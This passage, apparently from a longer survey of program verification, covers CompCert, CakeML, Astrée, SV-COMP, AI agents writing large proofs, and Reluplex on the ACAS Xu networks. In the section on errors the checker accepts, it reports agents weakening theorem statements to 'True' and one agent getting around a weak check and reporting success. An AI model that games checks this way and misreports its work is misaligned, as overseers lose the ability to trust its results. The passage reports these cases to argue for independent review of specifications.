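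Engineers also use validators without a machine-checked proof, though these provide weaker evidence. Berard and Kreckel's *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes how Framatome, which makes nuclear reactors, uses CompCert for software that shuts reactors down safely. Control engineers draw a diagram of connected blocks, such as an adder that feeds a multiplier, and a generator turns the diagram into C. Another program then checks that the C code has the same blocks and connections, and that each block runs before the blocks it feeds. Unconnected blocks may run in either order, so the checker can't compare the code with one expected sequence. Framatome requires the checker and the generator to share no source code, which makes it less likely that the same fault would affect both. CompCert compiles the C code only after the check succeeds.

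### Size and effort

The published totals for CompCert come from Leroy's 2009 paper, his 2011 paper *Verifying a compiler*, and a 2016 paper by Leroy and colleagues. These totals include the compiler itself, because its verified parts are written as Rocq functions.

| Year | Lines of Rocq | Person-years | Lines per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 42,000 | 3 | 14,000 |
| 2011 | 50,000 | 4 | 12,500 |
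| 2016 | 100,000 | 6 | 16,700 |

seL4's two refinement proofs took 11 person-years for 165,000 lines, or 15,000 lines a year, so the two teams worked at about the same rate with different proof assistants. AbsInt, the company that sells CompCert, still gives the 2016 totals in *The structure of CompCert*. The current figures are probably higher. According to CompCert's project site, the compiler has since gained support for RISC-V and 64-bit Arm processors, and the developers moved one more feature of C, bit fields, into the verified part in 2021. Version 3.17 came out in February 2026.

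Leroy gave a breakdown only for 2009, when the compiler's algorithms made up 14 per cent of the 42,000 lines, or about 5,900 lines. The definitions of the programming languages took another 10 per cent, and the proof took the remaining 76 per cent. CompCert therefore had between five and six lines of proof per line of compiler, compared with 22 or more per line of verified C for seL4. The ratio is lower partly because a line of Rocq usually does more than a line of C. It is also lower partly because seL4's team needed 55,000 lines to connect its C code to a model in Isabelle, a step CompCert doesn't need because its compiler is already written in the proof assistant's language. However, CompCert's users must trust the tool that translates the Rocq functions into OCaml, an ordinary programming language, and the OCaml compiler.

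CompCert is also easier to divide into parts than a microkernel. In 2009 each pass took between 1,500 and 3,000 lines to specify and prove, and the passes depended on one another only through the intermediate languages between them. The definitions of those languages do not appear in the final theorem, so anyone relying on it needs to accept only the definitions of the source language and the assembly language. The source language definition took 1,100 lines.

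### Errors in the unverified parts

Several parts of CompCert lie outside the proof. Monniaux and Boulmé list the preprocessor, the lexer (which splits the source text into symbols), and elaboration (which simplifies the program and adds types). After the last verified pass, unverified code expands some compound instructions, such as those that copy blocks of memory, and prints the result as assembly text. An ordinary assembler and linker then produce the executable. For some processors, AbsInt sells a validator, Valex, that compares the executable with CompCert's assembly code.

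Regehr and his colleagues built Csmith, which provides an independent test of whether the proof made a difference. It generates random C programs that avoid undefined behaviour. The testers compile each program with several compilers, run the results and compare the outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler has a bug. Over three years they reported 325 bugs in 11 compilers. They found both crashes and miscompilations in each of the commercial compilers within a few hours.

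Csmith also exposed miscompilations in CompCert 1.6. One function tested whether −1 was less than or equal to a logical expression that is always 0 or 1, and the compiled code wrongly returned false. This bug and five similar ones were in the unverified front end, and Leroy responded partly by extending the proof to cover more of it. Two other bugs involved functions that needed a lot of memory for their local variables. The compiled code contained an offset of 44,432 bytes, too large for the instruction's 16-bit field. CompCert's definition of PowerPC assembly omitted this limit, so the proof did not rule out the invalid instruction. The assembler rejected the code, so these two bugs did no harm. Csmith also triggered a handful of crashes.

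The testers found no errors in CompCert's verified middle end, the optimising passes between the front end and machine-code generation, although every other compiler they tested had bugs there. By early 2011, after testing equivalent to one processor running for about six years, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which they could find no wrong-code errors.

The evidence that CompCert compiles correctly is strong, but it partly reflects how little CompCert optimises. In 2016 it had no loop optimisations, so it had fewer opportunities for error than GCC. Regehr ran a million random programs through version 2.0 and another million through version 2.1 with heavy inlining, and found no miscompilations. He ran the same tests on GCC and Clang, another widely used compiler, with their optimisations off, and the only miscompilation in either run was one by GCC. CompCert's advantage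 over unoptimised compilation is the speed of its code, which ran at least twice as fast as unoptimised GCC code on PowerPC and Arm processors in tests by Leroy and colleagues. With standard optimisations on, GCC's code was about 15 per cent faster than CompCert's, but Regehr expected that GCC and Clang would then miscompile a few programs in every million.

More miscompilations have since been found, and the ones that Monniaux and Boulmé describe in the official releases were also in unverified code. On four families of processor, the code that expands memory copies mishandled cases where two of its registers were the same, and CompCert silently produced wrong instructions. In another case, the printing code put the arguments of a rarely used multiplication instruction in the wrong order. Berard and Kreckel have since written a verified replacement for the memory-copy expansion in Chamois-CompCert,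 a version of CompCert maintained by French researchers. Monniaux and Boulmé worry less about the proof assistant. Its developers have found about one critical bug a year, but a compiler writer would be very unlikely to trigger one by accident in a way that let a wrong optimisation through.

In March 2026 AbsInt, with guidance from Airbus, finished qualifying CompCert for a computer used on ATR 42 and 72 passenger aircraft. According to the project site, this was the first time the use of a compiler could earn certification credit for critical avionics software.

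### CakeML

CompCert's theorem covers compilation only as far as assembly code, and it concerns functions in Rocq rather than the program that users run. CakeML is a programming language in the same family as OCaml, and its compiler's proof covers both the machine code and the program that users run. The compiler is a function in the logic of the HOL4 proof assistant. It produces machine code directly, so it needs no external assembler. Compiled programs also include verified code for reclaiming unused memory and for arithmetic on integers of any size.

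The developers obtained a working compiler by bootstrapping, or using the compiler to compile itself, in four steps:

1. They proved in HOL4 that, for every CakeML program, the compiled code behaves as the source program does.
2. A tool translated the compiler from a HOL4 function into a CakeML program, and proved that the two compute the same results.
3. HOL4 evaluated the compiler function on this program. The result was the compiler in machine code, along with a theorem that the function returns exactly this code.
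4. The theorem from step 1 holds for every CakeML program, including the compiler, so the machine code correctly implements the compiler function.

*Computational Logic* (2017) attributes the success of this method to HOL4's ability to handle the compiler's full binary code. The compiler was the largest program the developers had verified with their own tools, according to the CakeML project's site.

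Because CakeML is bootstrapped, its users don't have to trust the two tools that CompCert relies on to turn its proved functions into a running program. They still have to assume that HOL4 is sound and that the definitions of CakeML and the processors are accurate. The project has also verified the hardware design of one processor, Silver, as *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems* (2021) describes.

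HOL4 is harder to remove. It is written in ML, so in principle CakeML could compile the proof assistant that checked CakeML's proof. *Metamath Zero* (2019), a paper on a competing project, points out that CakeML lacked features that HOL4 needs. CakeML could run a simpler proof checker called Candle, but Candle used a different version of the logic and couldn't handle many of the techniques in the compiler's proof.

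CakeML's compiler has 12 intermediate languages, compared with 11 for CompCert in 2016, and generates code for six processor architectures. *Metamath Zero* estimates that CakeML's proof took about 14 hours to run in 2019. Running time depends on the computer and the proof assistant, so it can't be compared with CompCert's totals for lines of proof or person-years.

Other compilers can reuse much of this proof. The compiler for Pancake, a language for writing device drivers, has its own first few passes and two new intermediate languages, then uses CakeML's passes and their existing proofs. According to *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025), the compiled driver has the same inputs and outputs as its source program, provided it has enough stack space. This condition is needed because source programs have no fixed memory limit, but real machines do. CakeML's developers have also built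 a way to calculate how much memory a program needs, so they can prove that a particular program will not run out.

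## Programs whose proofs were produced automatically

The seL4 and CompCert teams wrote their proofs largely by hand, at about 15,000 lines per person-year. Two other methods need far less hand-written proof. A static analyser, which examines a program's source code without running it, computes the proof itself, but only for narrow properties such as the absence of run-time errors. AI agents, which are language models that can write files, run tools and react to the results, write proofs of much stronger properties in proof assistants. One such proof, for a small operating system, is 1.6 million lines long.

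### How a static analyser works

Astrée is a static analyser for C programs that researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began writing in 2001. It uses abstract interpretation, a method that runs a program on sets of possible values instead of single values. The interval bounds for the alarm network worked in the same way, but programs also have loops. This loop stores sensor readings in an array of 100 entries and returns to the start when the array is full:

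```
int t[100], i = 0;
while (1) {
    t[i] = read_sensor();
    if (i < 99) i = i + 1; else i = 0; }
```

The program is safe if i always lies between 0 and 99. The analysis starts with the range [0, 0], which grows to [0, 1] after one pass through the loop and to [0, 2] after two. In other loops the range could grow forever, so the analyser removes the upper limit and makes another pass. If i is below 99, its next value is at most 99, and otherwise its next value is 0, so the new range is [0, 99]. A further pass leaves this range unchanged. It therefore covers every value that i can have, and the program never reads or writes outside the array.

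The computed ranges include every value that can occur, which makes the method sound. They may also include values that cannot occur, so the analyser may give a false alarm, a warning of an error that can never happen.

Ranges for single variables are often too crude. *The ASTRÉE Analyzer* (Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of a rate limiter, whose output Y follows an input X but changes by at most D per step. X lies between −128 and 128, and D between 0 and 16. On each pass, S is the previous output and R = X − S is the change needed to reach X. If R is at least D, the new output is S + D. An analysis that keeps a separate range for each variable must allow this to be 16 more than the highest previous output, so the upper bound rises by 16 on every pass and never settles.

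Astrée solves this by also tracking sums and differences of pairs of variables. R + S equals X, so R + S is at most 128. The program computes S + D only when R is at least D, and therefore at least 0. S is then at most 128, and the output is at most 128 + 16 = 144. The same argument gives −144 as the lower limit. The true limits are −128 and 128, and Astrée reports −261 and 261 because it picks its bounds from a preset list. These looser bounds still rule out an overflow.

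Digital filters, which smooth signals, need another kind of bound. Each step slightly rotates the region of possible values, so a corner of any box or octagon drawn around that region moves outside the original shape. Cousot and colleagues added ellipses, which still fit inside their original outline after the rotation. They point out that having a user supply the correct range for the filter's output would not have helped, because the analyser could not have shown that the range holds from one step to the next.

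Astrée also accounts for rounding, which many network verifiers ignore. An example in École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* takes a large number, adds 1 to it, separately subtracts 1 from it, and computes the difference between the two results. The answer should be 2, but the program prints 134,217,728. The original number lies exactly halfway between two values that the result variables can hold, so adding 1 makes it round up and subtracting 1 makes it round down.

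### Airbus flight-control software

In November 2003 Astrée proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, has no run-time errors. The analysis took 1 hour 20 minutes on a PC. Cousot and colleagues later published results for three programs of this kind.

| Lines of C | Memory | Time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | 599 MB | 46 minutes | 0 |
| 226,000 | 1.3 GB | 3 hours 57 minutes | 0 |
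| 400,000 | 2.2 GB | 11 hours 48 minutes | 0 |

The largest of these programs has more than 50 times as many lines as the part of seL4 that the 2009 proof covered. Analysis time grew faster than the code, since 5.7 times as many lines took 15 times as long. The A380's flight-control software is larger still, at a million lines according to Cousot (2007). Its analysis took 14 hours, again with no false alarms, according to a 2019 summary from the IEEE Control Systems Society.

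The theorem is much narrower than seL4's and does not show that the program moves the rudder correctly in response to the pilot. It rules out behavior that the C standard leaves undefined, such as dividing by zero or reading outside an array, and arithmetic overflow on the given machine. It also covers any programming guidelines and assertions that the user adds.

Flight-control code is also easier to analyse than a kernel. Astrée does not accept programs that use recursion or allocate memory as they run. A generator writes most flight-control code from diagrams, which makes it repetitive, so a million lines of it contain far fewer distinct patterns than a million lines written by hand.

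Reaching zero false alarms takes work. A general-purpose analyser may raise an alarm on 10 to 20 per cent of a program's basic operations, according to the École Normale Supérieure. Even at 1 per cent, people would have to check 1,000 alarms in a program with 100,000 operations. Delmas and Souyris describe in *Astrée* how Airbus engineers dealt with the alarms on a control program of about 200,000 lines. Each analysis took about six hours, and the first produced 467 alarms.

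One frequently used routine caused 140 of the alarms, because the analysis made its output range hundreds of times wider than its input range. The engineers could not fix this themselves, so Astrée's developers added an option to the tool. Another 316 alarms came from a routine that estimates values between the entries of a table, or from code that depended on its results. The routine divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries. The entries always differ by more than 1, but Astrée kept a range for each position in the table and allowed both positions to be the same, which would make the difference zero. The alarms disappeared when the engineers set Astrée to analyse each position separately. Neural network verifiers do the same when they split a problem into cases.

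At least one of the last 11 alarms was a real error. The code checked that two hardware registers each held at least 25 before dividing by their sum, but the registers could change between the check and the division. The engineers eventually reached zero alarms.

The engineers wrote hints for the Astrée analyser, but no proof. They also specified the range of every input and supplied simplified versions of some external functions. For example, their sine function could return any value between −1 and 1. The trusted base includes these ranges and simplified functions, along with Astrée's own code.

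A program like this has almost no hand-written proof relative to its code, but the developers worked for two years before the A340 result, and much of their effort went into adding kinds of bound suited to flight control. An ellipse that handles one digital filter also handles thousands of others, so the effort per line falls as Airbus analyses more code of the same type.

### The software verification competition

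The closest software counterpart to the network competition is SV-COMP, which has compared automatic verifiers for programs since 2012. In 2026 its organisers ran 61 verifiers on 36,402 tasks in C. As *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* explains, each task consists of a program, a property and the expected answer. There are six properties:

- the program never calls a given function, which usually marks an error;
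- it uses memory safely;
- it releases all its memory before it ends;
- its signed integers never overflow;
- its threads never interfere by accessing the same data at the same time without coordination;
- it always terminates.

Each verifier has 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per task. A correct proof earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 32, so one wrong proof cancels 16 correct ones, close to the ratio of 15 in the network competition. Unlike in the network competition, the organisers know the answers, so they rarely miss a wrong proof. They also ran Infer, a tool designed to find bugs rather than prove their absence, without its developers' participation. It finished with −131,447 points in the largest category.

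The results in SV-COMP's *15th Competition on Software Verification* (2026) and the organisers' report show how much performance depends on the kind of program.

| Category | Tasks | Winner | Share of the maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error function never called | 14,375 | CPAchecker | 55% |
| Memory safety | 4,145 | Symbiotic | 73% |
| Programs with several threads | 3,124 | Deagle | 82% |
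| No integer overflow | 8,218 | UParalizer | 83% |
| Real software systems | 4,394 | Mopsa | 38% |

Many of the tasks are small. About three-quarters of those on memory safety and integer overflow come from Juliet, a collection of short artificial programs with and without planted flaws. CPAchecker earned every available point on Juliet's memory-safety tasks. The tasks from real software include Linux device drivers, standard command-line utilities and a security module by Intel. The best verifier on these tasks, Mopsa, earned well under half the points. Like Astrée, it uses abstract interpretation.

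SV-COMP also requires verifiers to support many of their proofs with a correctness witness, a file of facts that make the proof easier to repeat. For the sensor loop, the main fact would be that i lies between 0 and 99 at the start of each pass. A separate program, the validator, checks that one pass preserves this fact and that the property follows from it. The validator has only five minutes, and the verifier gets no points for the proof unless a validator confirms its witness.

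The competition has no correctness witnesses for memory safety or for programs that rely on arrays or floating-point numbers, and witnesses for multithreaded programs don't yet affect the score. For all these tasks, the organisers accept any answer that matches the expected one. In the final round, the verifiers used nine years of processor time, and the validators that check witnesses used eight.

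SV-COMP's experience suggests that checking claimed proofs in the neural network verification competition would require a shared file format for each kind of property, independent validators, and almost as much computing as the verification itself.

### Proofs written by AI agents

Because the proof assistant checks an AI-written proof, nobody has to read it to trust it. People do have to read the theorem.

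The largest example so far is xv6, a small Unix-like kernel for teaching operating systems. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified the kernel's 6,657 lines of C and assembly with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The development has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq and took 102 days, including building a new framework for reasoning about hardware.

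The theorem specifies what can appear on the console. If the user types `echo hello world`, the system may print only "hello world" or one of a list of error messages. The theorem also covers several other commands, combinations of commands, and power failures. For example, text saved to a file must still be there after a reboot. The proof therefore has to cover the file system, memory protection, the disk driver and eight processor cores running at once.

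The proof goes further than seL4's in several ways. It also covers multiple processor cores, the start-up code and the assembly, and it applies to the bytes of the compiled kernel, so it does not rely on the compiler being correct. xv6 was not designed for verification, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich made only minor changes to it apart from fixing bugs. The proof is therefore better evidence than seL4's that existing code can be verified, at least at this size.

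The xv6 proof covers less in other ways. It doesn't show that one program cannot learn another's secrets, a property the seL4 team proved separately. It also doesn't guarantee that the system ever responds, so a kernel that printed nothing would satisfy the theorem. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 in an emulator to confirm that it does produce output.

Verification uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel. It also uncovered a bug in the official formal description of RISC-V processors, which is part of the proof's trusted base. The proof exposed this bug only because the kernel used the faulty part of the description.

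Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the framework in detail and were heavily involved in designing the specifications and the intermediate layers of the proof. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. Rocq has checked the theorem and the proof is public, but the 102 days and the division of labour are self-reported.

In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) translated the verified core of CompCert from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. One expert directed agents that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and later GPT-6 Astra. Of the expert's 1,071 messages, 88.8 per cent concerned coordination and only three gave technical direction. The agents needed little technical guidance because they could work from CompCert's existing definitions, theorems and finished proofs.

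The agents completed all but 471 of the 4,908 proofs in an automatic stage. For the rest, the expert started sessions on particular files and allowed the agents more time, but did not suggest how to prove anything. Lean has checked the result, which depends on no axioms beyond Lean's standard three.

Lean cannot check that the translated theorem means the same as the original, so Wang and colleagues relied on reviews by other agents and on tests. They compiled 18,807 programs with both versions, and the intermediate code was identical at all nine stages they compared. This is strong evidence, but not proof, that the two developments are equivalent.

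Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-6 Astra to improve the compiler in each proof assistant, with 24 hours of active work in each. On 29 small programs, code from the Lean version ran in 11.7 per cent less time than code from the original CompCert, and code from the Rocq version in 2.3 per cent less. Both versions kept the correctness theorem, and the agent repaired the proofs without human help. Because there was only one attempt in each language, it is unclear whether Lean itself made the difference.

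### Costs on benchmarks

Short proofs about code have become cheap to produce. VeriContest is a set of programming problems with solutions and specifications written for Verus, a verifier for Rust. Its creators found that leading AI models struggled mainly with writing proofs. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that agents have since proved every theorem in the benchmark using Lean. The median proof took three minutes and cost about a dollar. A run that started with a cheaper model proved every theorem at a third of the recorded cost.

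The developers sell code verification, so they have a financial interest in the result, but Lean has checked every proof. They concede that they don't yet know how well their method works on customers' code, which, unlike the benchmark, doesn't come with specifications already written.

Costs also depend on how agents divide the work. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) describes a system that chooses which of four specialised agents to use for each step. On five Lean benchmarks, it cost up to 30.9 per cent less than the strongest competing system on problems that both solved.

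These results are a weak guide to how much work it takes to verify a kernel. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) points out that earlier benchmarks built from real Rocq proofs consist almost entirely of sequential programs. They leave out concurrency and shared mutable memory, which are a large part of what makes kernels hard to verify.

### Errors that the checker accepts

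Translating CompCert exposed a weakness in AI-written proofs. When Wang and colleagues first had the agents' translations reviewed, they found that 1,091 theorem statements had become `True`, which Lean accepts without any supporting argument. The files had compiled without errors, and without the review the agents could have "proved" all 1,091 immediately.

The agents also made the opposite mistake when they translated a theorem about floating-point numbers without two of its assumptions, which made it false. Agents trying to prove it later found a counterexample and restored the assumptions. This kind of mistake tends to surface because a false theorem has no proof, but the checker gives no warning when a mistake weakens a theorem, because the weaker theorem is easier to prove.

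In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents wrote 44,653 lines of Isabelle and 87,245 lines of Rust for programs that check the answers of automatic solvers. The agents' own checks had passed in every case where reviewers found a fault. One checker had a complete proof but could still print the wrong verdict because of a fault in how it reported its result. Independent reviews, comparisons with other programs and tests with deliberately planted errors revealed the faults.

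*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that agents wrote and verified in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for proof. One routine, for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, was correct for only one of the settings it was supposed to support. Another mixed up the order of data when deriving a key, yet passed every proof. The developers had never specified the properties that these two routines violated. In a third case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

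It therefore matters who wrote the specification. CompCert's users and developers had examined its specification for nearly two decades before the agents copied it. The xv6 specification is new, but its final theorem describes behaviour that any user can recognise. A specification that an agent writes for its own code has neither advantage, unless someone else reviews it.

### Lines of proof as a measure

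A long proof can be easier to find than a short one. To prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n from 0 to 255, a person might notice that n² + n = n(n + 1) and that one of any two consecutive numbers is even. A machine could instead calculate all 256 results and check that each is even. The second proof is over a hundred times longer but requires no insight. It also proves less, since the first works for every whole number.

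The Lean and Rocq versions of CompCert establish the same theorem, but the Lean version has 391,963 lines and the matching Rocq files have 149,038. Part of the gap comes from differences between the two languages, and the Lean total includes comments and blank lines. One person produced the Lean version in six weeks, while the Rocq version took a team many years. Leroy and his colleagues had already done the hard part, which was finding definitions and invariants that work together.

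The next table compares the AI-written developments with two hand-written ones. The rates for the AI projects are calculated as if everyone named worked full-time throughout, so the true rates may be higher.

| Development | Lines | Human time | Lines per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, two refinement proofs (2009) | 165,000 | 11 person-years | 15,000 |
| CompCert (2016) | 100,000 | 6 person-years | 16,700 |
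| CompCert4Lean | 391,963 | 1 person for 6 weeks | 3.4 million |
| xv6 | 1.6 million | 2 people for 102 days | 2.9 million |

The studies of seL4 found that effort rose in proportion to proof length, but they measured proofs that people wrote. At seL4's rate, the xv6 proof would have taken 107 person-years. People would have written a shorter proof by finding general lemmas and building automation, because each line takes them time. Agents have much less reason to keep proofs short.

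Proof length still gives some indication of how hard a program is to verify. The xv6 proof has about 240 lines of proof per line of kernel code, compared with 27 for the verified part of seL4 in 2009. Some of the difference arises because the xv6 proof follows individual steps within machine instructions and allows for several cores acting at once. The rest comes from how agents write proofs, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

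The amount of computing used is an alternative measure, but it also has problems. Wang and colleagues recorded 83.5 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, or about 213,000 for every line of Lean in the finished core. This is an undercount because about 3,000 sessions left no record of their usage. Most of the tokens came from agents rereading the same material, which takes much less computing than writing new text. About 59 per cent of the tokens went on reviewing and repairing the translated definitions and theorem statements, so checking that the agents had the right theorems took more computing than proving them.

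## The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

Like Astrée, neural network verifiers run without a hand-written proof. Researchers often test them on a set of small networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that tells an unmanned aircraft whether to turn when another aircraft comes near. ACAS Xu's developers computed the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Certified avionics hardware may not have room for it, so researchers trained neural networks to approximate the table in less than 3 megabytes.

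*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of these networks with a new verifier of the same name. Earlier verifiers could handle only networks with 10 to 20 neurons in a single hidden layer. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network's inputs are continuous, so no number of tests can cover them all.

### The networks and two of their properties

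Each network takes five inputs.

| Input | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | Distance to the other aircraft, the intruder | 0 to 60,760 feet |
| θ | Direction of the intruder, relative to the drone's heading | −π to π |
| ψ | Heading of the intruder, relative to the drone's heading | −π to π |
| v_own | Speed of the drone | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| v_int | Speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |

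The system chooses a network using the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which the designers represented by nine values from 0 to 100 seconds. This gives 5 × 9 = 45 networks. Each has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total and about 13,000 parameters, so the whole system has about 600,000 parameters.

Each network scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

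Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 3 requires that if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the drone, the network does not advise clear of conflict:

```
If    1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800,  −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06,  ψ ≥ 3.10,
      v_own ≥ 980  and  v_int ≥ 960,
then  some other advisory scores lower than clear of conflict.
```

Property 2 concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the drone. Clear of conflict should never be the worst choice:

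```
If    ρ ≥ 55,947.691,  v_own ≥ 1145  and  v_int ≤ 60,
then  some other advisory scores higher than clear of conflict.
```

Property 3 shows that the network raises an alert, but the alert would come too late to be of much use. In the situations it covers, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would close the remaining distance in less than a second.

### How Reluplex decides a property

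Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property. For property 3, such an input lies in the stated region and gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score.

Reluplex builds on the simplex method, a standard way to find values that satisfy a set of linear equations and limits. Everything in a ReLU network is linear except the ReLU itself, which outputs its input when on and zero when off. Reluplex therefore treats each neuron's input and output as separate variables, lets them temporarily violate the ReLU rule, and repairs the violations one at a time.

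Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x and two neurons:

```
h1 = ReLU(x)
h2 = ReLU(−x)
y  = h1 + h2
```

Suppose we want to know whether any x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with every value at zero and proceeds as follows.

| Step | x | Neuron 1, input → output | Neuron 2, input → output | y | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
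| Start | 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 → 0.5 | 0 → 0 | 0.5 | Neuron 1 should output 0 |
| Repair neuron 1 | 0 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0 → 0 | 0.5 | Neuron 1's input should equal x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.5 | −0.5 → 0 | 0.5 | None |

The answer is yes, at x = 0.5, and Reluplex never had to consider whether a neuron was on or off.

A harder question for the same network is whether any x between −1 and 1 gives a y of at least 1.5. Each neuron can output at most 1, so the simple bounds only show that y is at most 2, which doesn't rule this out. Repairs don't settle it either. If h1 is 1 and h2 is 0.5, the first value requires x to be 1 and the second requires x to be −0.5, so repairing either neuron breaks the other.

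After five repairs to the same neuron, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases. If neuron 1 is on, x is at least 0, so neuron 2 outputs 0 and y equals x, which is at most 1. If neuron 1 is off, x is at most 0 and y equals −x, which is also at most 1. y cannot reach 1.5 in either case, so no such x exists. Two neurons could have required four cases, but deciding whether one neuron was on or off also determined the state of the other.

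The same effect made the aircraft networks feasible to verify. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10 per cent of the neurons was enough to fix the rest. Proving property 6 took 548,496 splits, but they were nested at most 50 deep in a network with 300 neurons.

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no method is likely to be fast on every network. Such a method would also lead to fast solutions for a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Their proof encodes logic puzzles as networks, and the competition's puzzle benchmark uses a similar construction.

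### Results in 2017 and 2025

The next table gives the 2017 results for all ten properties. The share of the input space assumes that the ranges listed earlier cover everything a network can receive.

| Property | Situation and requirement | Networks | Share of input space | Result in 2017 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: clear of conflict scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 1 in 5,000 | 41 hold, 4 undecided | 110 |
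| 2 | Same situation: clear of conflict is not the worst | 36 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 holds, 35 violated | 23 |
| 3 | Directly ahead, approaching: clear of conflict is not the best | 42 | 1 in 40 million | All hold | 7.8 |
| 4 | Directly ahead, moving away more slowly than the drone: same requirement | 42 | None, as ψ is fixed at 0 | All hold | 3.5 |
| 5 | Near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | 1 in 180 million | Holds | 5.4 |
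| 6 | Far away: clear of conflict | 1 | 1 in 2,000 | Holds | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | All | Undecided | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previously weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | 1 in 920 | Violated | 11 |
| 9 | Nearby, previously weak right: strong left | 1 | 1 in 32 million | Holds | 28 |
| 10 | Far away: clear of conflict | 1 | 1 in 29,000 | Holds | 5.5 |

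The hours are totals over the networks in each row. Property 4 took about 5 minutes per network on average and property 1 took 2.7 hours, while property 6 took two days on a single network. Reluplex solved each of eight much simpler questions in 2 to 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three of them and reached the four-hour time limit on each of the other five.

Reluplex solved 166 of its 171 instances in about ten days of computing. The 2025 competition used 186 instances, because it checked properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, and it allowed 116 seconds for each. Three tools, nnenum, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, solved all 186, each finding that the property holds in 139 and is violated in 47. PyRAT missed one and CORA missed three. Faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement, but nnenum ran without a graphics processor.

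The competition did not check the 139 proofs, so the best evidence that they are correct is that separately developed tools agree. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic and corrected the accumulated error when it grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

### What a violated property means

A violation doesn't show how common the offending inputs are or whether the aircraft would collide.

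The 35 violations of property 2 occurred because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so a drone that has just been turning may keep turning even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues judged this acceptable, which means the fault was in the property. The violation of property 8 was a real error, because the network's output differed from the table it was meant to approximate. Simulations had already suggested this, and the team planned to retrain the network.

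If the 2017 results are right, these account for 36 of the 47 violations in the 2025 competition. The other 11 come from cases that Katz and colleagues left undecided or did not check. For example, they did not check properties 3 and 4 on three networks, which the system uses when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another 60 seconds. The competition checks these networks, but "clear of conflict" may well be the right advice in that situation, so a violation there would not necessarily be a fault.

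### How much the ten properties cover

Only five of the 45 networks have any property beyond the first four. For the other 40, the properties cover about one part in 5,000 of the input space. Property 7 covers the whole input space of one network, or 2.2 per cent of the system's total, and the other properties together add about 0.02 per cent. Kaulen and colleagues report only totals for the benchmark, which don't show whether property 7 holds.

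These shares treat all inputs as equally likely, which they are not in real flights. Property 1, for example, concerns a drone flying at 1,145 feet per second or more and an intruder flying at 60 or less, which must be rare.

A region property can cover less of the input space than local robustness does. Katz and colleagues also checked one network for robustness around five input points, and found that proof time rose steeply with the distance allowed. For one point, the proof took 6 seconds at a distance of 0.01 and four hours at 0.1. If each of the five input variables is scaled to a range of width 1, the box at distance 0.1 covers 0.2⁵ of the input space, or one part in 3,125, which is more than property 1 covers and far more than property 3 does.

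Region properties are still stronger than robustness in another respect, because they restrict what the answer may be, not just whether it changes. A network that advised "clear of conflict" throughout a head-on approach could be robust there but would violate property 3.

The ten properties fall far short of functional correctness. Property 3, for example, rules out only one of the five advisories and allows a turn in either direction. A full specification would give the right advisory for every input. The lookup table comes close to that, but none of the ten properties compares a network with the whole table. Exact agreement with the table might not be desirable, because Katz and colleagues report that the networks sometimes outperform it.

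### Properties of a whole state space

Two other benchmarks in the 2025 competition involve more demanding properties but smaller networks. Cersyve has networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters for nine control tasks, and its properties must hold for every state within the limits of the task. Each network includes a safety certificate, a function that marks some states as safe.

A car braking towards a wall shows how such a certificate works. Suppose the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and we mark a state as safe if the stopping distance is no longer than the distance to the wall. At 10 metres per second and 12 metres from the wall, the car needs 10 metres to stop, so the state is safe. One second later the car is moving at 5 metres per second and is 4.5 metres from the wall. It now needs 2.5 metres to stop, so the margin is still 2 metres.

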